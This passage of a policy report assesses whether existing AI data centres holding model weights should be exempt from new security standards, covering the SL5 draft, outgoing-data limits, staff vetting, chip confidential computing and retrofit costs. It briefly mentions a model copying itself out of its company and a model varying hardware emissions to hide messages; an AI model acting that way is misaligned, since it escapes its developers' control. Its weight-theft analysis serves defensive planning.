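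In September, AWS said that it could not restart several damaged sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), which carried an AFP report. Most customers in the UAE had been able to resume work elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy. In Bahrain, AWS had "exhausted every option" for recovering anything customers had not already moved.

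AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, so a rule made today would treat both as existing sites. But their age had little to do with what happened. Chan notes that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites are meant to keep intruders out and can't stop missiles. A stricter standard against theft would mostly have required better versions of these measures.

The one advantage of a new site is that its owner can still choose where and how to build. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE is considering underground data centres. The owner of a finished hall can do much less. WilmerHale recommends protecting or moving exposed cooling, power and generator equipment during construction, and some of that could be done later at greater expense.

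Storing copies of model weights in several distant places protects a developer against losing them in a drone strike, but each extra copy can make theft easier. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres to increase redundancy, which is sensible for keeping services running. But if the second site is exempt from the security standards, the developer reduces some of the risk of losing the model while increasing the risk that someone steals it.

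Emergencies make this worse. After the strikes, AWS told its customers to move to other regions, and a developer in that position would take whatever capacity it could find. Lawmakers could require developers to name a compliant fallback site in advance. Otherwise, a regulator would have to choose during a crisis between a long service interruption and allowing covered weights into an exempt hall.

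### Whether old sites hold old models

Supporters of an exemption can argue that much of this hardly matters, because developers will put their best models on the newest chips and use the old chips for old models, leaving little worth stealing at exempt sites.

Weights do lose value with age, because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the leading closed developers. Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in May 2026. On cyber tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July. Once a closed model is older than the gap, a would-be thief can download a roughly equally capable model instead of stealing the closed one.

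A simple measure of a theft's benefit is the head start it gives over people who wait for an open model. This head start equals the gap minus the time since the stolen model's release. The table assumes that the gap stays the same.

| Age of the model when stolen | Head start with a four-month gap | Head start with a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 months | 9 months |
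| One month after release | 3 months | 6 months |
| Six months after release | None | 1 month |
| One year after release | None | None |

So if an old site holds only models more than a year old, exempting it probably adds little risk. But a site that holds an unreleased model, even for a short test, is in the most dangerous row of the table. The timing of the theft also matters, because a thief who copied a model when it was new has already had the head start by the time the model is a year old.

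The claim about what old sites hold is the weaker part of the argument. Nobody can tell from a building's age which models are in it, and developers have good reasons to run new models on older chips. Justin Copie, whose company is a partner of AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is. Partners who sell cloud services have an interest in saying so, but if he is right, few developers can spare an entire older site for models that most users have abandoned. Colossus 1 and the other large sites described earlier have far more computing power than an archive would need.

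#### When an older model still matters

The average gap between open and closed models can hide large differences between tasks. An open model might match a closed one on most tests and still be much worse at one dangerous task, such as finding security flaws. A thief interested in that task would care about the longer gap. Gaps could also widen if open-weight developers fall behind or stop releasing their most capable models for safety reasons. A regulator who exempted models older than seven months would need to check that figure regularly.

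A stolen model can also contain information that an open model does not. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it is hard to prove a model has not memorised sensitive information from its training data. If the developer trained it on private material, the weights may remain sensitive long after other models have surpassed it. The weights could also help an attacker prepare attacks on the developer's current model, especially if the developer built that model by training the stolen one further.

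An exemption would also leave the site's know-how exposed. RAND says research ideas are spread over code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. Its main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge so that no single place or person has all of it. An old site with only retired models may still have an up-to-date copy of the training code, which would be worth stealing and which a rule about weights would not protect.

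### How the definition of "existing" lets new risks in

Exempt sites change after the rule, so the exposures above may not shrink over time as they would if the sites stayed the same. The wording of the exemption determines which changes it covers.

An owner might build a second hall next to an exempt one. If the law exempts the whole campus, the second hall is exempt too, even if it holds the latest chips and models. If the law exempts each hall separately, the second hall has to comply, but the two may share a gate, a power supply and a management network, so an intruder could get into the new hall through the old one. The US memorandum on federal data centres counted any substantial expansion as new, which avoids the first problem but not necessarily the second.

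Gradual chip replacement creates a different gap. Suppose a hall loses its exemption when the owner replaces at least half of its chips in a single project. An owner who replaces a fifth immediately and another fifth every six months will have replaced every chip after two years without losing the exemption. Adding up all replacements over, say, three years would close this gap, because this owner would then lose the exemption with the third batch, after one year.

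Leases can delay an upgrade even when the developer wants one. WilmerHale advises owners and developers to write security duties into their contracts, along with rights to inspect and test equipment, replace a supplier and end the agreement. The contract should also specify who approves access and who responds to an incident. A developer with an older long lease that lacks these terms may have no right to inspect the hall or make the landlord improve it.

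If a rule for AI sites exempted rented halls until their next contract, as the federal memorandum did, a developer with a one-year lease would have to comply within a year, while one with a ten-year lease might have most of a decade. The two could be storing equally capable models in neighbouring rooms. If a landlord and tenant added floor space to an old lease without extending its term, it would also be unclear whether the new space was exempt. A rule that uses contract dates therefore needs a final deadline for everyone, and should treat any added capacity as a new contract.

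### An inventory of covered weights

Whether an exemption would be cheap or dangerous depends mostly on something outsiders can't see, which is where developers keep covered weights. A regulator could settle much of the argument by requiring each developer to report, for every copy:

- the model, its release date, and whether it is still unreleased
- the site, and when it opened or last changed substantially
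- what the copy is for, such as training, serving, testing or backup
- whether the copy is encrypted, and where the key is
- which other sites share its management network or staff accounts
- who owns the site, and when the contract ends

Lawmakers could exempt existing sites at little risk if those sites would hold only encrypted backups and models well past the gap, and if their networks were separate. If the sites were serving the newest models, an exemption would leave exposed the models the standard is supposed to protect. What the sites hold might well differ between developers, in which case a rule based on each site's contents would work better than one based on its age.

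A one-off inventory of weight copies would soon be out of date. Guo and Tomlinson observe that auditors traditionally check a system at one moment, while AI data centres change constantly. They recommend automatic records at every point where someone handles the data. For weights, the system would add an entry whenever someone makes, moves or deletes a copy. Inspectors would still have to look for unrecorded copies, since a forgotten backup is likely to be missing from the inventory.

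The full inventory would be very useful to a thief, because it would show which sites hold the best models and how well each is protected. The regulator would need to guard it about as carefully as the weights, but could still publish a few summary figures, such as the number of existing sites that hold covered weights and the age of the newest model at any of them.

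## Which protections can be added to a running site

Once a regulator knows which old sites hold covered weights, it can ask how much their protection could be improved. Some controls are working rules that a developer can introduce while the machines keep running. Others are built into a wall or a chip, so the owner has to replace that part to get them.

### The SL5 draft and its six-month switch

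The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026, gives the most detailed account of the slow controls. A web edition, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), has the same version number but lists an update dated 4 June 2026. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk by Thiergart on the standard.

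The draft assumes that attackers have the large staff and budget described earlier, and that they can also use the access to other people's systems that their state has built up over decades. Its main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, which gives rival states a reason to steal or sabotage the models. They therefore want to protect research code, training data and the models' outputs as well as the weights. They also count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, though version 0.1 has no measures specifically against this.

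Version 0.1 covers only controls that a company has to plan years ahead, such as construction, chip purchases and a vetting programme. It is written as additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. To reach full SL5, a site that meets version 0.1 would also need most of the controls in existing high-security frameworks, including one that the US Department of Defense uses for classified cloud systems.

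The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months, which depends on this early planning. Six months might be enough to cut outside connections, move the weights to an isolated network and withdraw access from staff without clearance. It would not be enough to order a new kind of chip or rebuild a hall that lacks radio shielding, so the developer would already need a site with the right walls and machines.

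### Two-person approval, stored keys and approved software

Two-person approval is probably the quickest control to add. It requires two authorised people to agree before an action such as copying the weights can go ahead. Thiergart and colleagues want software to enforce this, for example by giving each person part of a cryptographic key that is useless without the other part. At least one of them must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

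Suppose, for illustration, that 20 employees can each copy the weights, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to sell them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 18%. If every copy requires two people, at least two employees must be willing, and the chance of that is about 1.7%. Those two must also be on duty together, which is hard to arrange if staff are rotated randomly among the 190 possible pairs. But one dishonest employee may recruit another, which would reduce the benefit.

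Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions doesn't interrupt the training run, but those actions have to wait until that person responds, including at night. NIST's catalogue warns organisations to consider this delay where safety may depend on an immediate response. A developer could exempt emergency shutdowns, since switching a model off doesn't release its weights.

Encrypting stored weights takes more work. The storage system scrambles the files with a secret key, and a separate tamper-resistant device holds the key. The device releases the key to a server only if the server's request passes its checks. A list of controls from RAND combines encryption with limits on which job roles may read the weights. The device's checks can also cover the server itself. Nvidia describes a system that releases a model's key only after the server proves it is running the expected software.

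At an existing site, most of the work is encrypting the checkpoints already stored. The 90-day training run described earlier produced 2,160 checkpoints. If each is 2 terabytes (TB), one machine encrypting 2 gigabytes a second would need 25 days to encrypt them all. If the developer first deletes all but a dozen, the machine needs a little over three hours. The developer also has to erase the unencrypted originals, including any in backups, or the encryption protects only the new copies. A server must decrypt the weights to use them, so encryption protects an archive much more than a model in service.

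With an approved-software list, a machine can run only the programs on the list. The SL5 draft requires engineers to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs near covered weights. It also bars researchers there from interactive coding, in which they type commands and see the results at once. Many researchers work this way every day, so installing the controls may be easier than changing researchers' habits.

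Thiergart and colleagues reduce the disruption by allowing unreviewed code to run elsewhere on the protected network, inside confined machines with few privileges. AI systems that write and run their own research experiments would also work there. At a running site, the owner could first use the list only to record what it would have blocked, then start enforcing it once engineers have dealt with the false alarms.

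### Separate networks

A separate management network keeps the tools for controlling machines away from ordinary traffic. In the design that Guo and Tomlinson describe, administrators use a management zone to configure servers, storage and networks, handle accounts and check logs. The software that schedules jobs and looks up network addresses often runs there too.

The owner can divide the site into separate networks by installing a second set of switches and cables or by changing the settings on the existing switches. Changing the settings is quicker, but an intruder who takes over a switch may be able to undo the separation. Most servers can keep computing during either change. But a mistake in moving the job scheduler could stop the whole cluster, so a careful owner would move one service at a time.

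SL5 requires much more separation. The draft bars the protected network from connecting to any outside network. A site that serves customers over the internet would have to end that service or move it to other machines before joining the protected network.

Engineers can work from a distant office only if it meets the same physical security standard as the data hall. At least two devices from different manufacturers encrypt each link between the sites, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. An owner can add these devices to a running site fairly easily. Adding the office is harder because it needs secure walls of its own. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that persuading leading engineers to move to remote data centres would be extremely hard, so most developers would probably have to build such offices.

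### A limit on outgoing data

A physical limit on how fast data can leave the site can make theft very slow, even if an intruder gets past the other controls. The SL5 draft sets this limit in hardware and still allows incoming data to travel at full speed.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, is a 2 TB file. A thief might compress it to a quarter of that size, with some loss of quality. The last column of the table assumes four bytes per token of output.

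| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 TB | Time to send 0.5 TB | Output the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds | 3.1 billion tokens a second |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 31 million tokens a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 310,000 tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 tokens a second |
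| 100 kilobits a second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 3,100 tokens a second |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole link, which would block legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. A thief who uses only a tenth of the link to avoid notice needs ten times as long. If the developer's security team usually finds an intruder within a week, a limit of 10 megabits a second protects the full file but not the compressed one, while a limit of 1 megabit a second protects both.

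The limit suits research sites better than public services. If a million users each receive 50 tokens a second, their answers need 1.6 gigabits a second, enough for a thief to copy out the full weights in 2.8 hours. Spreading the service over 20 sites cuts the traffic at each to 80 megabits a second, so a thief at one site would need 2.3 days. But a thief with access to all 20 could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and still finish in 2.8 hours. A regulator would therefore need to check the combined limit across all copies of a model as well as the limit at each site.

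Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the developer send less data out by removing the working notes a model writes before its answer, combining results, or keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the limit. They state that they assume the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A small, 20-gigabyte model could leave in 4.4 hours at 10 megabits a second, so it would need other protection.

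Installing the device should take weeks rather than years. Making sure all traffic goes through it could take much longer at an old site, where separate lines may serve building controls, suppliers and backups. One forgotten line would defeat the limit, and so would a person carrying out a disk. This is partly why the draft combines the limit with searches for network weaknesses and strict control of entrances.

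### Keeping each copy in one facility

Because of the limit, each weight enclave must stay in a single facility, which is the draft's most disruptive rule for large developers. A developer may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, so it must use encrypted disks for transfers above the limit.

This makes it hard to train one model across distant sites. During training, the sites must keep exchanging corrections to the weights, called gradients. A full set of gradients contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so each exchange for the 2 TB model is also about 2 TB. Exchanging gradients once a minute requires about 267 gigabits a second. Exchanging them once a day requires only 185 megabits a second, but a link that fast would also let a thief take the full weights in a day. Engineers can compress gradients so that a slower link is enough, but a thief could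 still use whatever speed the link allows.

Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that several sites could get round this by carrying out reinforcement learning separately and exchanging gradients once a day on physical disks. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule, and ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made secure enough to relax it.

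Applying the rule to an existing campus also depends on what "facility" means. If it means one building, a developer with a cluster spread over four buildings would have to fit the next covered model into one of them. If it means a group of buildings joined by protected cables, the developer could keep using all four and improve the cables between them, which must run through hardened pipes with alarms even when the data is encrypted. The appendix also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

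### Staff vetting

A developer can start vetting existing staff immediately, but finishing takes time. Under the five-level scheme in the SL5 draft, everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The developer repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the middle level must also report foreign contacts. Those at the next level must also give notice of travel, and those at the highest level accept some restrictions after they leave the company.

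Employees can keep working provisionally while they are being vetted if the developer adds other safeguards, so the site can keep running, although some people may later lose their access. Thiergart argued in 2025 that government clearance was too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that the strict division of information common in US government programmes would reduce the companies' productivity too much.

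Private vetting avoids some of that delay, but the vetters have less access to government records and intelligence. The draft's open questions include how to check non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow developers to monitor staff as closely as planned.

The rule that two people with top clearance must be present in the most secure areas also affects staffing. Keeping two people there at every hour of the week takes 336 hours of work, or more than eight full-time jobs of 40 hours, before holidays and illness. Hardware often fails, and a technician without top clearance needs an escort throughout the repair. An old site with only three or four suitable people would have to repair machines at fixed times and leave some chips idle in between.

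### Doors and shielded rooms

A double entry door, also called a mantrap, is a small space between two doors that cannot be open at the same time. After a person enters, the outer door locks, and the inner door opens only after a second check. Sensors detect anyone who tries to follow the person in. The SL5 draft requires a mantrap at every entry and exit of the secure area.

Most running sites could probably install these in months by converting one entrance at a time. Staff doors are easy to convert. Loading entrances are harder because they have to admit complete server racks, and so are emergency exits because they must still let people out in a fire. If a small hall lacks the floor space, the owner could close some entrances instead of converting them all.

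The room itself is much harder to change. Thiergart and colleagues base their construction rules on the US standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The secure area needs:

- walls, floor and ceiling that form one continuous barrier, including where pipes, ducts and cables pass through
- enough soundproofing to stop people outside from listening
- no windows, unless safety rules require them, and then only shielded ones that don't open
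- shielding against radio signals, and power equipment that stops anyone from learning about the computing by measuring the supply
- no wireless devices, cameras or microphones for meetings
- alarms on every entrance and motion sensors inside, with guards who can respond in five or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the protected material

An owner can remove wireless devices in a day and install alarms in stages. But the continuous barrier has to pass beneath heavy racks, above cable trays and around cooling pipes that are in use, so builders would probably have to empty much or all of the hall. An owner with spare space could build a secure room in one section, move the covered models there and then work on the next section. Under a sensible upgrade trigger, the secure room might count as new even though the building is old.

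Guard response time can also depend on where the site is. The standard for classified rooms allows 15 minutes if the material is stored in approved containers whenever the room is unoccupied, and five minutes if it is not. A training cluster cannot be stored in a container overnight, so the five-minute limit seems more likely to apply. A remote site might need guards stationed there permanently to meet it.

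Inside the room, the systems that process covered weights also need shielded racks. The draft's target is to cut emissions by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so only one ten-billionth of the signal's power escapes. One concern is that a capable model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a hidden message.

Shielded racks are easier to buy than a new building, but moving existing servers into them means shutting the servers down and fitting new cooling and cable connections. A good time to do this is when the operator replaces the chips. Under the draft, the racks do not fully replace the shielded room, but a regulator might accept them as a compensating control at an old site. The draft leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. A lower figure could make them easier to fit into older halls.

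The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that the facility meets these rules. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this gives compared with government approval. Self-certification would give less assurance at existing sites, where the person certifying a difficult conversion may also be under pressure to reopen the site.

### What each generation of chips can do

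The controls described so far mostly try to keep thieves away from a server. Chip features can still protect the weights after a thief has taken control of the server. Memory isolation stops software on the server's main processor from reading the AI chip's memory. Encrypted links protect data as it moves between chips. Attestation provides a signed report of the code and settings a chip is using, which a developer can check before sending the weights.

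Nvidia makes about 92% of AI chips, according to *CloakLM*, so its products largely determine which protections existing sites can add. Some large clusters use chips designed by Google or Amazon, which a regulator would have to assess separately.

The H100 was Nvidia's first AI chip with confidential computing, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains, so sites cannot turn on this protection on older Nvidia chips. On an H100, the protection also depends on the server's main processor, which handles the weights before they reach the H100 and starts the work there. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also describes the two processors as parts of one protected system.

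Nvidia's Hopper chips have different protection modes for one chip and for eight. The eight-chip mode protects the chips and the four switches between them, and isolates the chips from the server's other software. Nvidia removed encryption from the links in this mode to make it faster, so someone who could tap the links might be able to read the data.

Blackwell, the next generation, fills that gap in servers of up to eight chips. In its B200 and B300 servers, Nvidia encrypts the links and puts a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. An attestation service compares reports from the AI chip and the main processor with a known-good configuration.

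Many large sites use Blackwell chips in racks of 72, with Nvidia's own Grace processors. Super Protocol (2026), a seller of confidential-computing services, reports that Nvidia announced support for existing racks of this kind only in October 2026. In that version, customers have to build and secure the server's entire software stack themselves. If this is right, owners may be able to gain some protection without buying new chips, but they will need skilled engineers.

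Nvidia's newer Rubin generation extends confidential computing to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. The Vera main processor also has its own confidential computing, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Nvidia calls this the first rack-scale protected environment.

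| Nvidia system | Memory isolation | Encrypted links between chips | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hopper | No confidential mode | No confidential mode | No confidential mode |
| Hopper servers (H100, H200) | Yes, with a suitable main processor | Not in the eight-chip mode | Yes, including the switches |
| Blackwell servers (B200, B300) | Yes, with a suitable main processor | Yes, for up to eight chips | Yes, together with the main processor |
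| Grace Blackwell racks | Reportedly announced in October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Vera Rubin racks | Yes, across the rack | Yes, for 72 chips | Yes |

A large training cluster contains many such groups. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on two clusters of 24,576 H100 chips each. With eight chips per server, each cluster has 3,072 groups, while racks of 72 chips would give it about 341. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a different high-speed network usually connects machines in separate racks. The developer has to encrypt traffic on that network too, or a thief can read it by tapping the network.

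#### Switching the features on

Owners of suitable chips may still have to upgrade their servers before using protected mode. For Hopper's eight-chip mode, Nvidia's release notes call for compatible system software and an AMD or Intel main processor with the right security features. If a server's processor lacks those features, the owner has to replace it or the whole server. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that customers can move a model into protected mode "with a few keystrokes" and without changing their code, which may be true once the server is ready.

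Engineers have to restart the chips to turn on the protected mode. They can do this after saving a checkpoint, one group of machines at a time, but a run that needs every machine will pause. They should also test the training software in that mode first, since a fault found later would waste much more computing time.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) divides adoption into three levels. A company can use the features on individual servers, across the network or within the workloads themselves, and each level adds security. A site could therefore meet a rule that requires only suitable chips even if nobody has turned the features on, or if a server that fails attestation still receives the weights.

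### What Blackwell lacks and later chips may add

Thiergart and colleagues judge that Blackwell falls short of SL5 because it relies on the server's main processor for both memory isolation and code verification. They want the AI chip to enforce both protections itself, so that it can block access even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. A paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describes the same two designs, one with protection built into the AI chip and another that extends the main processor's protection to it.

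Physical tampering is a second gap, because a chip has to work on unencrypted data while it computes, and someone who could open the chip or probe its memory might read the weights. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection wherever unencrypted data exists, possibly including a mechanism that erases the data during an attack.

The remaining gap is that Blackwell has no mechanism to stop an intruder from combining approved operations to copy the weights. One program might read a small part of the weights to measure performance, another might convert numbers to text, and a third might write a log. Each is harmless alone, but an intruder could run them in a sequence that copies the weights into the log a little at a time.

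Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that keeps the main processor outside the trusted part of the system and has the AI chip's firmware check the order of tasks. The second is to combine small operations into larger fixed ones and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in sequence. An existing site could try the second because it needs no help from the manufacturer, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

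Rubin's encryption makes it harder to steal data by tapping the connections inside a rack, which is one of the draft's requirements. But the main processor is still part of the protected system, so wider encryption does not by itself give the AI chip independent control. It also doesn't stop an intruder from misusing approved operations, or protect data inside a chip that someone has physically opened. Rubin is a substantial improvement for a site that is replacing its chips anyway, but a regulator shouldn't assume that buying it is enough for SL5.

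#### Features that software cannot supply

A software update cannot add a secret identity key to a chip that was made without one. Nor can it add circuits that let the AI chip block the main processor, dedicated circuits for encrypting links at full speed, secure key storage inside the chip, or physical tamper protection. Thiergart and colleagues write that designers must include these features before sending the finished design to the factory, and advise developers to tell manufacturers what they need during the design phase, years before delivery.

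Software can enable features that the installed hardware already supports. Hopper's eight-chip mode, for example, needed a particular driver and firmware version, but the chips already had the necessary circuits. An owner who is told that an update will add a feature should therefore check that the installed chips can support it.

Software can also provide partial substitutes. *CloakLM* rearranges a model's weights in a chip's memory, so that someone who copies the memory has trouble rebuilding the model. It covers only serving and leaves training for future work. A regulator might accept such a tool for a limited time at an old serving site. It would offer poor protection against a state attacker, who might study the software and work out the arrangement.

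Some protection also depends on how the owner bought the chips. Under the SL5 draft, developers should test a sample before accepting a delivery and inspect important components for tampering before first use. The owner of an existing site can test the chips late, but can no longer supervise their manufacture and transport. The owner may have to replace components with an unclear history even if they pass every test.

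*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical change of hardware, a tamper-resistant "secure weight module" that would store a model's weights and do all the computing on them. Outside software could request an answer but not read the weights. Such a device might eventually fit into an existing hall and make the security of the surrounding building less important. It is still a proposal, so lawmakers can't count on it when they set a deadline.

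### RAND's case for a new building

RAND proposes designing data centres from scratch for secure inference (running a trained model). The design would leave out everything that inference doesn't need. It would divide the facility into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, the one-way gateways mentioned earlier. Mathematical proofs would show that the rules for exchanging data between the parts work as intended. RAND applies this approach at every level, from the overall plan to the circuits.

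An old hall is a poor starting point for such a design because it has accumulated years of equipment and software for many purposes. Each extra part gives attackers another possible way in and makes the system harder to verify. Thiergart said in 2025 that reaching SL5 would depend on radically reducing complexity, and she listed as an open question whether companies could run models at SL5 at all. RAND now says they can, under tight conditions.

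RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government that needs a stable model for sensitive analysis could accept these limits much more easily than the operator of a frequently updated chatbot with millions of users could.

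RAND considers the technology proven but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so we can be more confident in the components than in how much time or effort a finished facility would take. A developer would also still need another secure site to train the model. RAND makes a good case for building new facilities for a small number of especially sensitive uses, but gives less reason to abandon an old site where the developer only needs SL3, which RAND thinks companies could introduce within a year.

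### When an existing site could add each control

The times below are rough estimates for a site that already has ordinary commercial security. "Months" means the owner can do the work without replacing most of the chips or emptying the hall.

| Control | When an existing site could add it | What it interrupts or depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Months | Sensitive actions wait for a second person |
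| Encrypted storage with keys in dedicated hardware | Months | The developer must find and erase unencrypted copies |
| Approved-software list | Months | Researchers lose interactive coding near the weights |
| Separate management network | Months | Administrators move services in stages |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Months | All traffic must pass through it, and large transfers need disks |
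| Staff vetting | Months to begin, longer to finish | Some employees may lose access |
| Double entry doors | Months | Entrances close in turn and need enough space |
| Memory isolation and attestation | Months with suitable Hopper or Blackwell servers, otherwise at chip replacement | Machines restart, and some main processors may need replacing |
| Encrypted links between chips | Months if the installed chips support them, otherwise at chip replacement | Hopper's eight-chip mode lacks them |
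| Shielded racks | At chip replacement | Servers shut down, and cooling and cables need changes |
| Isolation controlled by the AI chip, with full tamper protection | At a later chip replacement | Manufacturers must first offer suitable chips |
| Sealed and radio-shielded hall | Only by building anew, or emptying and rebuilding the hall | Covered models must move elsewhere during the work |
| RAND's secure inference data centre | Only by building anew | The operator accepts fixed software and limited connections |

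## What upgrades cost, and who must show that they are worth it

Emptying and rebuilding a data hall costs far more than changing who may copy the weights, but companies publish almost no prices for either. The available figures cover ordinary data centre security or general building costs, and most come from trade bodies, suppliers and property brokers.

### Security's share of the budget

According to *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), physical security takes 5% or less of a data centre's building budget, and sometimes under 1% at large companies. An older rule of thumb was 1% to 1.5%, which Dunton thinks is too low for many current projects. She is managing partner of a security company, and her publisher, the Security Industry Association, is a trade body, so both have an interest in larger budgets. Her percentages may also exclude fences and gates, which builders usually count as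 construction rather than security.

To turn these shares into dollars, we need the price of a building. Encor Advisors' *How Much Does a Data Center Cost*, a property broker's guide for Canadian clients, puts an AI data centre at $20 million or more per megawatt, or $30 million to $40 million with its computing equipment. These figures are rough because the guide doesn't always specify which country's dollars it means. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses about 130 kilowatts, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Firms 'Getting Creative' To Squeeze AI Into Older Buildings*. At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips need about 180 megawatts. At $20 million per megawatt, the building would cost about $3.6 billion, and 1% to 5% of that is $36 million to $180 million. The $150 million upgrade in the earlier invented example would be about 4% of the cost of the building, or 2% to 3% of the cost with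 equipment.

Dunton warns that when builders cut security spending, the work tends to be done later as a retrofit. Some owners discover after the warranty has expired that parts of a system are missing or wrongly installed. The cost of upgrading an old site can therefore include work the owner has already paid for.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that US AI data centres need an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion for computing. The think tank doesn't explain how it arrived at the $2 billion and cites only Encor's price guide for it. The amount looks small, even as a rough guess. The broker Cushman & Wakefield counts $492 billion of data centres under construction in North America, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Spending 1% to 5% of that on physical security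 would come to about $5 billion to $25 billion.

At $150 million per site, $2 billion would pay for 13 upgrades. Nevo's proposed full-scale SL5 facilities alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. The American Security Project focuses mostly on keeping services running through attacks and power failures, so its estimate is a poor guide to the cost of preventing theft by states.

### What engineers say about older halls

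Operators and engineers at an industry event in Virginia said that fully retrofitting older data centres for AI equipment is rarely viable, and that building design, cost and the risk to customers' running machines can rule out even partial retrofits, Bisnow reports. They were discussing power and cooling, but several of the same obstacles apply to security work.

Julie Coates, whose company has data centres in buildings more than 100 years old, described one where the ceilings were too low and the floors too weak for a customer's equipment. Her team was considering spreading the equipment over several floors. Shielded racks would put more weight on those floors, and a cluster on three floors has more doors, pipes and cable openings to seal than one on a single floor.

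These problems probably matter less at large training sites, many of which are recent and have floors designed for AI racks. They matter more at rented halls in cities, where developers may want to serve users.

Doors and fences are easier to upgrade. Ted Lewis, a sales manager at the security entrance company Boon Edam, recommends starting at the perimeter and working inwards so the site can keep running. In FMJ's *Upgrade or Retrofit*, he suggests reusing wiring and card readers where possible, but says older sites may need to relevel floors or reroute cable pipes. He gives no prices, and his company sells some of the products he recommends.

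### The cost of idle chips

At a large cluster, lost computing time can cost more than the building work. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each earn $2.50 an hour. If all of them stop, the owner loses $6 million a day, or $180 million in 30 days.

The price of $2.50 is an assumption, since rents vary with the chip and the contract. As a rough check, Encor's figures put the cost of an equipped site for 100,000 Blackwell chips at $5.4 billion to $7.2 billion. Over five years, that is $1.24 to $1.65 per chip per hour, before electricity, staff, interest and profit. A rent of $2.50 is therefore plausible for these chips, but the table also shows a lower and a higher price.

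| How the owner schedules the work | Loss at $1.50 an hour | At $2.50 | At $4.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site stops for 30 days | $108 million | $180 million | $288 million |
| Five sections stop in turn, for 30 days each | $108 million | $180 million | $288 million |
| Five sections stop in turn, for 10 days each | $36 million | $60 million | $96 million |
| Whole site, during a chip replacement that already takes 20 of the 30 days | $36 million | $60 million | $96 million |
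| Five sections, each adding two days to its chip replacement | $7 million | $12 million | $19 million |

Upgrading a site one section at a time saves money only if each section takes less time than the whole site would. If every section needs the full 30 days, the owner loses as much as by closing the whole site at once, even though most of it is in service at any given time. There is also no saving if a training run needs all the chips at once, because closing one section then stops the rest.

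Upgrading a site one section at a time also puts builders next to running machines. Dunton describes this problem at new campuses that open in stages, where it complicates access and incident response. At a site with covered weights, the owner would have to vet or escort the builders.

Upgrading during a chip replacement is cheaper, but the weights stay exposed until then. Suppose quick controls have already cut the yearly chance of theft to 4%, a rebuilt hall would cut it to 1%, and the next chip replacement is two years away. Waiting raises the chance of a theft in those two years from about 2% to 8%, but it saves $120 million if the owner would otherwise stop the whole site for 30 days. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a theft would do less than about $2 billion of harm.

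Rent is an imperfect measure of the loss. Idle chips use little electricity, and a developer with spare capacity elsewhere can move some of the work. But a month's delay to an important model could cost much more than a month's rent.

Controls that let the chips keep running cost much less than those that stop them. At an assumed $200,000 a year per full-time job, keeping two cleared people in the most secure area at all hours would cost about $1.7 million a year, less than a third of the cost of one idle day.

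### The nuclear backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal test for deciding when a running reactor must meet a new requirement. It calls such changes backfits. The test is in section 50.109 of its regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Backfitting*, and works as follows:

1. The NRC checks whether the change is a backfit. A change to equipment, design, procedures or organisation counts if it results from a new rule, or a new staff interpretation of an old one. For newer plants, this protection starts with the construction permit.
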